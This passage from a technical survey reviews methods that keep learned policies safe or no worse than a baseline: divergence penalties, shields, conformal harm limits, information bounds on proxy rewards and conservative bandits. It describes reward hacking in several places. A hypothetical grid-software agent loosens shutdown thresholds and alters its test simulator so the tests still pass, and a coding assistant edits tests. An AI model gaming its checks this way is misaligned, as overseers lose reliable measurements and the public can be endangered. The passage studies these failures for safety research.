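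The assumption about the proxy lets the designers promise an improvement rather than only bounded harm, but it also limits how much improvement they can promise. However far the policy moves, the guaranteed gain can't exceed $r$ times the proxy's highest possible score, both in standard deviations. If $r$ is 0.6 and no score is more than 3 standard deviations above average, the guaranteed gain is at most 1.8 standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that for every $r$ between 0 and 1, there are problems where some policy improves both rewards but their bound never rises above zero, so it guarantees no improvement.

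### Experiments with occupancy penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with each kind of penalty in the traffic and insulin simulators, a pandemic simulator, a small grid world and RLHF. In the pandemic task the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. In the grid world a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. In this table of median true rewards, higher is better, and traffic and insulin are in thousands:

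| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

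In the insulin task, nearly all the benefit came from comparing occupancy instead of actions, and switching from KL to chi-squared added little. Chi-squared mattered more in the grid world. In the pandemic task, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on states alone, but it recovered only about a fifth of the gain from training on the true reward. In RLHF, where comparing occupancy is equivalent to comparing actions, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs.

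These results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward in each case. Designers who don't have the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way.

Nobody can compute an occupancy measure exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network, a *discriminator*, to tell the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. Its output gives an estimate of the density ratio. Liu and colleagues found that the original method trained the discriminator too little, and the resulting policies still sometimes did things the reference policy never did. More training made this rarer. Their theory bounds the estimation error by a quantity inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

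Liu and colleagues' policies had the best worst-case scores on these tasks and stayed competitive on the true reward. But the worst-case scores left out trajectories outside the reference policy's behaviour, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues also had to choose $r$, and picked the value with the best worst-case score, from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. Setting $r$ too low only makes the guarantee more cautious, but setting it too high makes the guarantee false. A good worst-case score is no evidence that the assumed correlation is right, because the score is calculated using that assumption.

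One version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. This rules out many strange rewards, so the policy can be less cautious. This version had the best worst-case scores when the list of features was right, but did worse when the true reward included features missing from the list.

### Shields and safety filters

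If designers can measure a harm directly, they can limit it and maximize reward within that limit, without having to assume anything about the proxy.

A classic *shield* blocks unsafe actions outright, which can be too strict when the limit is on average cost. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example in which the best policy with an average cost of at most 0.5 takes a risky action half the time, while a classic shield would never allow that action.

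The shield keeps a running budget for future harm. A learned critic estimates the least harm the agent could still achieve after each action. If the agent's plan would exceed the budget on average, the shield mixes in the safest action just often enough to bring the average back down to the budget. Suppose the budget is 1, the plan would cause 2 units of harm, and the safest action would cause 0.5. The shield then takes the safest action two-thirds of the time, which brings the average harm to 1.

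The designers have to specify the cost and the budget, but they don't need a model of the environment. The guarantee bounds the expected cost during and after training, and the bound depends on the critic's accuracy. In deterministic environments, the best shielded policy gets as much reward as the best policy that respects the budget, so the shield doesn't limit reward any further than the budget does. The critic's accuracy is the weak point, because the critic has to learn about rare, high-cost accidents from experience.

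A *predictive safety filter* relies on a known model of the environment instead. At every step, it plans a short way ahead and changes the proposed action if the plan would violate a constraint. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, built one for a simulated car whose learned policy proposes several ways to park. The filter picks the most probable collision-free trajectory. Safety here comes from the constraints rather than from closeness to a trusted policy, and the filter stays near the untrusted learned policy to preserve its skill.

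The filtered car reached a parking space in 98 of 100 scenarios when it planned one second ahead and in 99 when it planned two, with no collisions. With a simpler filter that followed only the most probable proposal, the car never reached a parking space in the 50 scenarios where a wall blocked the proposed route.

Jun and Joa also bound how much the filter can reduce return. But with a discount factor of 0.99, their bound is smaller than the largest possible loss only if the KL divergence between the filtered and original policies is below about 0.00005 nats in every state. If the filter always outputs one trajectory and the original policy spreads its choices over a continuous range, that divergence is infinite. The parking results are therefore better evidence than the theorem is that filtering reduces return only slightly.

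Neither method limits benefits that come without the specified harm. For example, the car can drive as fast and as skillfully as its learned policy allows, as long as it doesn't hit anything.

### Improving only where the model is reliable

Petrik and colleagues start from a model of the environment that may be wrong, with known limits on how wrong. They choose the policy that maximizes

$$\min_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \big[J_m(\pi) - J_m(\pi_0)\big],$$

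where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of environments consistent with those limits and $J_m$ is the return in environment $m$. Minimizing *robust baseline regret*, as they call it, guarantees a policy at least as good as the baseline in every such environment.

Subtracting before taking the minimum changes which policies are accepted. Suppose a new policy gains a delivery robot 3 points on the first half of a route, while the second half could be worth anything from 0 to 10 depending on traffic. If designers compare the new policy's worst case (3) with the baseline's best case (10), they reject the change. But both policies drive the second half in the same way, so the new one is 3 points better whatever the traffic, and Petrik and colleagues' method would accept it. Where the model is unreliable, the method falls back on the baseline's behaviour.

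The method requires a baseline and trustworthy limits on the model's error. Finding the exact solution is NP-hard, so Petrik and colleagues use an approximation. The guarantee puts no fixed cap on the benefit, and the new policy can depart from the baseline completely where the model is accurate. But like the offline floors, the guarantee doesn't cover harms that the reward leaves out.

### Harm to individuals

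A policy can improve the average outcome and still make many people worse off. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) illustrates this with four patients who can each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Giving everyone surgery both times produces the highest total outcome, 30, but four of the eight surgeries leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Using surgery only the first time lowers the total to 29 and the number of harmful surgeries to two, which reduces the harm rate from a half to a quarter of all treatment decisions.

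One method subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the estimated *harm rate*, the probability that the chosen action does worse for the person than a reference action would have. The penalty can outweigh an action's benefit, although the method never forbids a beneficial action outright.

Nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient under the other treatment, so Li and colleagues assume a statistical relationship between the two outcomes, which the data can't confirm. Suppose surgery is better by 1 point on average, and outcomes under each treatment follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Surgery then harms about 36% of patients if the two outcomes are uncorrelated, but about 13% if their correlation is 0.9. Both correlations fit the data equally well, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of them.

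Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, avoid this assumption by preparing for the worst case. They consider outcomes that are either good or bad, such as recovering or not. A person is harmed if they would recover without treatment but not with it. Using data from a randomized experiment, their method works as follows:

1. Flag everyone the treatment *might* have harmed, meaning treated people who didn't recover and untreated people who did.
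2. Use part of the data to learn a score for how promising treatment is for each person, given the possible harm.
3. For a new person, count the flagged people in the rest of the data whose scores are at least as promising. Add 1, and divide by the number of people in that data plus 1.
4. Treat the new person if the result is at most $\alpha$.

If the comparison data has 999 people and 60 flagged people look at least as promising as the new person, the result is 61/1,000. This is below $\alpha = 0.1$, so the new person gets the treatment. The flags include everyone who was harmed, so mistaken flags only make the rule more cautious. The probability that the rule treats and harms the next person is at most $\alpha$, however poor the score is. This holds at any sample size, provided the new person comes from the same population and treating one person doesn't affect another.

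In simulations designed so that the harm rate was as high as the data allowed, the method kept harm close to the 10% target. Three alternatives, including a standard method that maximizes average outcomes, far exceeded it. A 10% limit is still weak at scale, because a rule applied to a million people could harm 100,000 of them.

This guarantee sometimes caps the benefit. Jin and Egami give the example of an intervention that helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40%. If no one can tell in advance who will be helped, a 10% limit on the share of the group harmed allows treating only a quarter of the group. The recovery rate then rises from 40% to 45%, whereas treating everyone would raise it to 60%. The duality argument applies here too, because the benefit always comes with a fixed proportion of harm.

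### A large gain and a harm that nobody listed

When the benefit comes without the listed harm, the same rule can allow a large gain. Suppose nobody recovers from some disease without treatment. A new drug cures 60% of patients and kills another 5%, who would otherwise have lived with the disease for years. The designers record only whether each patient recovers.

No untreated patient recovers, so by this definition the drug can't harm anyone. The worst-case harm rate is zero, and the rule may treat every patient. Deaths caused by the drug count as failures to recover, the same outcome those patients would have had without treatment.

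Now suppose doctors currently give the drug to 1% of patients, and compare the rule with a density-ratio limit of 2 relative to the doctors:

| | Patients treated | Recoveries | Deaths from the drug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors' current policy | 1% | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| Density ratio at most 2 | 2% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Harm-rate limit of 10% | 100% | 60% | 5% |

The density-ratio limit controls the deaths even if nobody anticipated them, but it also prevents 98% of the recoveries. Once someone notices the deaths, the designers can add them to the outcome and decide whether a 60% chance of a cure justifies a 5% risk of death. The harm-rate rule determined the choice without taking that tradeoff into account.

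### How much would the designers have to specify?

Designers can fix an omission like this one after they discover it, but the main objection to this approach is that a capable enough system will keep finding new ones. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on periodic simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that begin when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could forbid both tricks, but they can't list all such tricks in advance.

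Marklund and colleagues turn this into a theorem about how much information the designers must provide. In their model, the true reward depends only on the final outcome. The designers first fix a proxy reward. The agent then learns everything about its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

They define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. A policy chosen with no information about the environment or human preferences is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. A superintelligent agent that perfectly optimizes a random goal is far more dangerous, because it would rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. Let $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ be the average and standard deviation of the true reward when such an agent optimizes the best possible uninformed goal. Performance is catastrophic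 if the average true reward falls below some threshold $V^\dagger$ between $\bar V$ and the uninformed policy's average.

The theorem needs two further conditions:

- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so knowing that one outcome is good tells the agent nothing about any other.
- The true rewards are independent of which outcomes turn out to be achievable.

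To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must then contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

bits of information about the true reward. $\mathrm{Bern}(x)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $x$. The number $p$ is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome, meaning the probability that a fully informed agent aiming for that outcome would bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face.

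A simplified case shows why attainability matters so much. Suppose each outcome has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being achievable. We can picture the outcomes as sorted at random into 1,000 groups, only one of which is achievable, and the designers don't know which. The agent will choose the outcome in that group that ranks highest under the proxy, so the top-ranked outcome in every group has to be reasonably safe. Making one group safe doesn't help with the others, so the bits required for each group add up. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001, each group requires about 4 bits, for a total of 4,000.

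If attainability is one in a billion, the total is about 4 billion bits. A yes-or-no judgment conveys at most one bit, so people would have to make at least that many judgments.

### How strong is the result?

The theorem by Marklund and colleagues concerns only the information needed to find some safe outcome, which can be far less than the information needed to describe that outcome in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, picking one out takes about 10 bits, however long its full description is. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a realistic coding agent might need millions or billions of terabytes, because a single outcome, such as a complete record of future prompts and logs, might take terabytes to specify. The theorem gives a figure that large only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. Four billion bits is only half a gigabyte. People can't supply that much by answering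 questions one at a time, but human writing contains far more text than that, though how much of it is usable information about preferences is a separate question.

The assumption that nothing generalizes is also very strong. People who learn that one blackout is bad don't need to learn it again for the next one. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known categories and every outcome in a category has the same reward. This version depends on how often a whole category is attainable. They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable or unattainable together.

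If outcomes in a category are attainable independently, however, the bound nearly disappears. If a category has a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. The information required then falls from about 4 million bits to about 6. Real categories presumably lie between these extremes, but the theorem doesn't determine where.

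### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a weaker optimizer can do some good with very little information. Let $P_0$ be a random choice among the best uninformed policies. The agent maximizes $\lambda$ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from $P_0$. (A larger $\lambda$ means *more* optimization, the reverse of the KL penalty coefficient in RLHF.) If there is some chance that these policies differ in true value, then however few bits the designers can provide, there is a proxy within that limit and a positive $\lambda$ for which the agent does better than any uninformed policy. They call this *Goldilocks' Law*, because too much optimization leads to catastrophe and none leaves the agent useless.

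As $\lambda$ increases from zero, the true return at first rises at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true returns under $P_0$, so any proxy with a positive covariance helps a little. The coding assistant's true return followed the same pattern, rising and then collapsing as its KL penalty weakened.

The theorem doesn't give a way to find the right proxy or the right $\lambda$, and the improvement could be tiny. The starting point is also a useless policy rather than a skilled one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that constraining a system "limits the potential value" it can produce, and they see continued learning about human preferences as one possible way around this. Their main theorem doesn't cover an agent that asks questions as it acts, because the designers can then use their bits on the outcomes that turn out to be achievable.

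### Do constrained designs escape the theorem?

Policies with a limit on density ratio, KL or chi-squared divergence fall outside the main theorem because they don't fully maximize the proxy. They are on the cautious side of Goldilocks' Law, and their benefits are capped.

The theorem still applies to lists of forbidden outcomes when the agent can predict the outcome of each policy with certainty. Forbidding an outcome then has the same effect as giving it a lower proxy reward than everything else, so the list counts as part of the proxy. A thousand prohibitions of 1,000 bits each add at most a million bits, which makes little difference if the requirement is 4 billion. Under the theorem's conditions, designers who rely on naming harms therefore have to name nearly everything that matters.

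An average-cost budget is harder to classify because how strongly it restrains the agent depends on the environment. The theorem doesn't directly cover such budgets, or rules about the actions themselves, such as a rule against touching the simulator whatever the result. But rules of that kind don't protect against harms that arise through permitted actions.

The objection is much weaker for a narrow system. The parking car can only steer and change speed, and its designers know how it moves and most of what it could do, so attainability is high and few bits are required. Jin and Egami's rule chooses between two options already tested in an experiment, so its worst mistake is to give everyone a treatment with an unrecorded side effect. In both cases the short list of possible actions provides much of the protection, though it isn't stated in either guarantee. An agent that can write and run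 any program has no such list, and limits on named harms leave it free to do anything its designers failed to name.

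## Performance floors paid for with measured gains

Designers who can measure the true reward after every action don't have to list harms in advance, because any harm that lowers the reward will show up in the total. The system can start from a trusted baseline, try something new, and return to the baseline if the results are bad. An offline system can't do this because it can't test actions missing from its records. A system that learns as it acts can keep a performance floor and still end up with the best available policy, even if that policy takes actions the baseline never takes.

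### Bandits and regret

The simplest version of this situation is the *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In each round, a learner picks one of $K$ actions and sees only that action's reward. Each action has a fixed average reward that the learner doesn't know at first, and picking an action doesn't change the rewards available in later rounds.

*Regret* is what the learner loses by not knowing the best action from the start. If $\mu^*$ is the highest average reward and $\mu_{I_t}$ is the average reward of the action taken in round $t$, the regret after $n$ rounds is

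$$R_n = n\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mu_{I_t}.$$

A learner that always takes an action worth 0.5 when another is worth 0.6 has a regret of 1,000 after 10,000 rounds. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $n$, so its average regret per round shrinks to zero. With $K$ actions, the best possible worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{nK}$, which is about 316 for 10 actions and 10,000 rounds. Regret to a baseline is defined the same way, but with the baseline's average reward in place of the best action's average reward $\mu^*$.

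A standard algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), computes a range of plausible average rewards for each action and takes the action whose range has the highest upper end. It therefore tries every action it is uncertain about, including bad ones, so it can lose a lot of reward early on.

### Exploring out of a surplus

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. Let action 0 be the current site, with average reward $\mu_0$. After every round $t$, they require

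$$\mu_{I_1} + \mu_{I_2} + \cdots + \mu_{I_t} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0,$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$ for this company. Each round on the current site earns $\mu_0$ but raises the requirement by only $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$. The difference, $\alpha\mu_0$, goes into a surplus that the learner can spend on tests.

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) gives a simple rule. The learner tries something new only if its total reward so far would meet the requirement even if the next reward were zero. Suppose the current site earns 0.5 every round, a new site earns either 1 or 0, and $\alpha = 0.2$. The required total then rises by 0.4 per round.

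| Round | Site | Reward | Total so far | Required total | Surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–4 | Current | 0.5 each | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | New | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 6–9 | Current | 0.5 each | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | New | 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 11 | New | 1 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 12 | New | 0 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

The first test fails and uses up the whole surplus, so the learner needs four more rounds on the current site before it can test again. After round 12, the surplus could cover three more failures in a row. A new site that always failed could never take up more than a fifth of the rounds. A new site that averages more than 0.4 adds to the surplus on average, even if it is slightly worse than the current site.

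This rule keeps the floor with certainty, and the floor applies to the reward actually received. In return, the learner must know the baseline's reward, at least to within a range, and no reward can be negative. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, keeps a floor on the average rewards of the chosen actions instead, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Each round has four steps:

1. For each action, compute the range of averages that its results so far make plausible.
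2. Pick the action with the highest upper end, as UCB does.
3. Add up the lower ends for all the actions taken so far and for this one.
4. If the sum is at least $(1-\alpha)\mu_0 t$, take the action. Otherwise, take the baseline action.

So the learner chooses what to try by an optimistic estimate and decides whether it can afford the trial by a pessimistic one.

### What the floor costs

Wu and colleagues prove that the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of order

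$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $L$ grows only logarithmically with $n$. Ordinary UCB has just the first term. Take $K = 10$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\mu_0 = 0.5$, and leave out $L$ and the constants. The second term is then 200, while the first is 316 after 10,000 rounds and 3,162 after a million. The floor matters less and less, and the average loss per round still goes to zero.

The second term arises because testing poor actions creates a shortfall, and each baseline round recovers only $\alpha\mu_0$ of it. Halving $\alpha$ therefore doubles the number of baseline rounds needed. Each of these rounds adds $\mu^* - \mu_0$ to the regret, so the floor adds no regret if the baseline is already the best action.

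A more obvious approach is to play the baseline until the surplus covers everything UCB could lose over the whole run, and then start exploring. This multiplies the main term by about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, or 20 in the example, instead of adding to it. Du and colleagues' rule does slightly better than Conservative UCB in theory, because the expected regret it adds doesn't grow with $n$.

No algorithm can avoid the added cost entirely. Unless $\mu_0$ is very close to 0 or 1, any algorithm that always keeps its expected total reward at or above $(1-\alpha)\mu_0 n$ has, on some problem, an expected regret of at least about

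$$\max\left\{\frac{K}{51\,\alpha\mu_0},\; \frac{\sqrt{Kn}}{7.2}\right\}.$$

This lower bound assumes only that the floor holds at the end of the run. Dropping the floor in earlier rounds therefore can't improve the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors, though it can still help in practice. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, an algorithm that had to meet the floor only at the end had low regret but broke the floor in the early rounds.

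If an adversary chooses the rewards, the added term in their bound rises to about $KL^2/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$. They leave open whether this increase is necessary.

### When a bad state outlasts the accounting

In reinforcement learning, an action also changes the state of the world, so the losses it causes may come later. Suppose a shop normally earns 10 a month. One month it orders differently and earns 12, but the order fills the warehouse with goods that sell slowly, and for the next five months the shop earns only 6 a month even under its old ordering rule. A learner that looked only at the first month would record a gain of 2, although the order lost the shop 18 over the six months. Returning to the baseline also no longer rebuilds the surplus right away.

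*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that checks a whole policy before running it. The algorithm makes a low estimate of the total reward from the proposed policy and every policy run so far, deducting for the time each policy takes to settle into its usual pattern. It runs the new policy only if this estimate is high enough compared with what the baseline would have earned since the start. The floor applies to expected rewards because even the optimal policy can fall below a floor on actual rewards through bad luck.

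The regret still grows like $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, as it does without the floor. But the bound on the time spent following the baseline also grows like $\sqrt{T}$, much faster than in the bandit problem. The proof assumes that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. The bound also depends on the longest average time that any policy takes to get from one state to another, which can be very long. When the task restarts after a fixed number of steps, the agent can't stay stuck in a bad state beyond the end of the episode, and the problem becomes much more like a bandit problem.

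Garcelon and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated warehouse with room for six items. The baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. The conservative algorithm met the performance floor at every value of $\alpha$ they tried. The ordinary version often fell below it during the first 15,000 steps, especially when $\alpha$ was small.

### Why a fixed allowance is too small

A floor set as a percentage lets the absolute loss grow over time. A fixed allowance, such as never falling more than 10 units behind the baseline in total, prevents this but greatly increases the worst-case regret to some other action. Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, shows that if the worst-case regret to one chosen action is at most $B$, the worst-case regret to some other action is at least of order $nK/B$, where $n$ is the number of rounds and $K$ the number of actions.

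With $n$ = 10,000 and $K$ = 10, $B$ = 100 implies a regret of about 1,000 relative to some other action, and $B$ = 10 implies about 10,000, up to constants. Average rewards differ by at most 1 in this setting, so a regret of 10,000 means missing the entire possible gain.

This is because testing uses up the allowance, $B$. Detecting that an action is better than the baseline by $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ trials, because random variation hides the difference in a smaller sample. If the action is instead worse by $\varepsilon$, those trials lose about $1/\varepsilon$ in total reward. Testing all $K$ alternatives can therefore lose about $K/\varepsilon$, which can't exceed $B$. As a result, the learner can't test for advantages smaller than about $K/B$, and missing an advantage of that size for $n$ rounds forgoes $nK/B$ in reward.

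Lattimore also describes every achievable combination of regrets. Up to constant factors, a learner can keep its worst-case regret to each action $i$ within $B_i$ exactly when

$$B_i \ge \min\Big\{n,\; \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{n}{B_j}\Big\} \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The proven constants are 8 in one direction and 252 in the other, so the numerical examples are rough. But the formula implies that if the regret relative to one action stays constant, the worst-case regret relative to every other action grows in proportion to $n$.

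This seems to contradict the results for conservative bandits, whose regret to the best action grows only like $\sqrt{n}$. The two agree because the conservative learner's permitted loss isn't constant. After $n$ rounds it may be $\alpha\mu_0 n$ behind the baseline, which is 500 after 10,000 rounds in the earlier example. Putting $B = \alpha\mu_0 n$ into Lattimore's formula gives

$$\frac{nK}{\alpha\mu_0 n} = \frac{K}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

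which is the same added cost as before, apart from the factor $L$. If the designers reduced $\alpha$ for longer runs to keep the total allowance constant, the worst-case regret would again grow in proportion to $n$.

### When testing is free

With *full feedback*, the learner sees after each round what every option would have earned, as an investor can look up the prices of stocks she didn't buy. The learner then loses nothing by testing options, and a constant allowance is enough.

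Ordinary learning algorithms can still fall behind a simple baseline in this setting. *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* (Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of two forecasters who take turns being right. Over $T$ rounds each is right half the time, so the best, the worst and the average all score $T/2$. A typical algorithm shifts about $1/\sqrt{T}$ of its weight toward whichever forecaster was just right, and that forecaster is wrong in the next round. Over the whole run, the algorithm falls about $\sqrt{T}$ behind a fixed half-and-half mixture.

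The paper's own algorithm starts with nearly all its weight on the fixed mixture. It doubles the weight on a learning algorithm each time the mixture falls clearly behind the best forecaster. Its regret to the mixture stays constant however long it runs, and its regret to the best forecaster exceeds $\sqrt{T}$ only by logarithmic factors. Some extra regret is unavoidable, because any algorithm whose regret to the best forecaster is of order $\sqrt{T}$ must, in the worst case, fall about $\sqrt{T}$ behind the average.

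Sani, Neu and Lazaric (2014), in *Exploiting easy data in online optimization*, replace the fixed mixture with any benchmark strategy, even one that itself learns. In each round their algorithm follows a new learner with probability

$$s_t = \frac{w_t}{w_t + w_B}$$

and the benchmark otherwise. The benchmark's weight $w_B$ never changes. The learner's weight $w_t$ starts at a small number $\eta$, with $w_B = 1 - \eta$, and after each round the algorithm multiplies it by $1 + \eta\delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is the learner's advantage over the benchmark in that round.

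The proof that this is safe is short. Each round multiplies the total weight by $1 + \eta s_t\delta_t$. The total starts at 1 and never falls below $w_B$, so

$$\ln(1-\eta) \;\le\; \sum_t \ln(1 + \eta s_t \delta_t) \;\le\; \eta \sum_t s_t \delta_t.$$

The last sum is the algorithm's expected gain over the benchmark. For $\eta$ up to 1/2, it is at least $-2\ln 2$, or about −1.39. If each round's loss lies between 0 and 1, the algorithm's expected total loss is therefore at most 1.39 more than the benchmark's. Over 10,000 rounds, with the recommended $\eta$ of about 0.015, its regret to the best fixed decision exceeds the learner's regret by at most about 607.

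### A baseline that does its own exploring

A constant allowance can also work when the learner sees only the results of its own actions, provided the baseline tries every action. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, consider a baseline that takes each action with probability at least $\delta$. They keep the expected regret to the baseline at most 1, while the regret to the best fixed strategy is of order $\sqrt{T}/\delta$, up to logarithmic factors. Lattimore's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns a baseline that always takes the same action. Here, following the baseline gives the learner information about the other actions.

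In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who always plays rock. Müller and colleagues' algorithm risks only a small constant loss, and its winnings against the always-rock opponent grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

The guarantee weakens quickly as $\delta$ shrinks. If the baseline makes an excellent move one time in a million, $\sqrt{T}/\delta$ falls below $T$ only after about $10^{12}$ rounds. Part of this delay is unavoidable. Müller and colleagues prove that for some baselines, any algorithm with constant regret to the baseline has worst-case regret of at least about $\sqrt{T/\delta}$ over long runs. For this move, that lower bound exceeds $T$ until about the millionth round, which is roughly when the baseline would typically first make the move.

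When each choice is made up of parts, the baseline only has to cover the parts. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies problems like choosing a route, where the learner sees the loss on each road it takes. The baseline must use every road some of the time, but it doesn't ever have to take the best route. Over $T$ rounds, the algorithm's expected regret to the baseline grows only like $\log T$, and its regret to the best route grows like $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, even if an adversary sets the losses. The algorithm works without knowing $T$ in advance. But if the baseline never uses some roads, keeping the regret to the baseline logarithmic can force a regret of order $T/\log T$ to the best route.

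### One decision and an untrusted forecast

Sometimes a system must decide whether to trust advice before it has any record of the advice's quality. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina study this situation using the *ski rental* problem in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (2024, a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper). Renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs $b$. The skier doesn't know how many days she will ski, but a machine-learned model gives her a forecast of unknown quality.

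Without a forecast, her best fixed rule is to rent for $b-1$ days and buy on day $b$, which never costs more than twice the optimum. If she trusts the forecast completely and it wrongly predicts a short season, she may go on renting for years, and the ratio of her cost to the optimum has no limit. Kumar and colleagues' compromise uses a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If the forecast is at least $b$ days, she buys on day $\lambda b$, and otherwise on day $b/\lambda$ (both rounded up). Her cost is at most $1 + \lambda$ times the optimum if the forecast is right and at most $1 + 1/\lambda$ times the optimum whatever happens. For skis that cost 100:

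| $\lambda$ | Buy on day, long season forecast | Buy on day, short season forecast | Highest ratio if the forecast is right | Highest ratio in any case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 500 | 1.2 | 6 |

No fixed rule can do noticeably better. To stay within 1.5 times the optimum when a correct forecast predicts a long season, she has to buy by day 51. If the forecast is wrong and the season ends that day, she has spent 150 when renting would have cost 51. Choosing the buying day at random lowers both ratios but doesn't remove the tradeoff. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the expected ratios are about 1.27 when the forecast is correct and 2.61 when it is wrong.

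Protection against a bad forecast therefore limits the benefit of a good one. The skier decides only once, so she has no measured gains to offset a loss from trusting the forecaster. If she faced the same choice every winter, she could work out after each season what every rule would have cost. Sani and colleagues' method would then let her learn whether to trust the forecasts while paying, in total, at most a fixed amount more than under the buy-on-day-$b$ rule, as long as seasons have a maximum length.

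### Floors for every round and every episode

In some applications, past gains can't make up for a bad round. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the expected reward in every round to be at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's. The learner must therefore use the results of other actions to infer whether an unknown action is safe before trying it, which is possible in this setting because the reward is a linear function of known features.

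Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, set a similarly strict limit on cost. One of their examples is the cooling of a data centre, where an old rule-based controller (the *policy prior*) keeps the temperature safe but wastes energy. A learning system could save energy, but a good average is little comfort if the servers overheat on one of its early attempts. They require

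$$J_h \le (1+\lambda)\,J_h^{\dagger} + hb$$

in every round $h$ of every episode, where $J_h$ is the system's total cost so far and $J_h^\dagger$ is what the prior's would have been.

The system can't observe $J_h^\dagger$ because the prior isn't running, so it relies on known limits on how fast costs and future states can change when the action changes. These limits show how far each action can safely be from the prior's. Unused room carries over to later rounds, much like a bandit learner's surplus.

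Suppose $\lambda = 0$ and $b = 10$, and each degree of difference from the prior's setting could raise the cost over the rest of the episode by as much as 5 units. The system can depart by 2 degrees in every round, or follow the prior for two rounds and then depart by 6 degrees once. If the best policy always differs from the prior by 6 degrees, the system can't follow it in every round, however long it trains. Yang and colleagues derive a bound on the reward lost, which doesn't shrink with more episodes and reaches zero only when $\lambda$ or $b$ is large enough. Their method maintains a performance floor by limiting departures from the prior, so it can also cap the benefit.

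In a simulation of scheduling computing work to reduce carbon emissions, the method never exceeded the cost limit. Ordinary reinforcement learning and a version with a limit on average cost both sometimes exceeded it.

### What the measurements have to capture

Like an offline floor, a floor on measured reward protects only what the measurements include. If the coding assistant's designers record only whether the test passes, every edited test adds to the surplus. If a person instead inspected each change and recorded its true reward, a few edited tests would use up the surplus, and the assistant would have to go back to the baseline.

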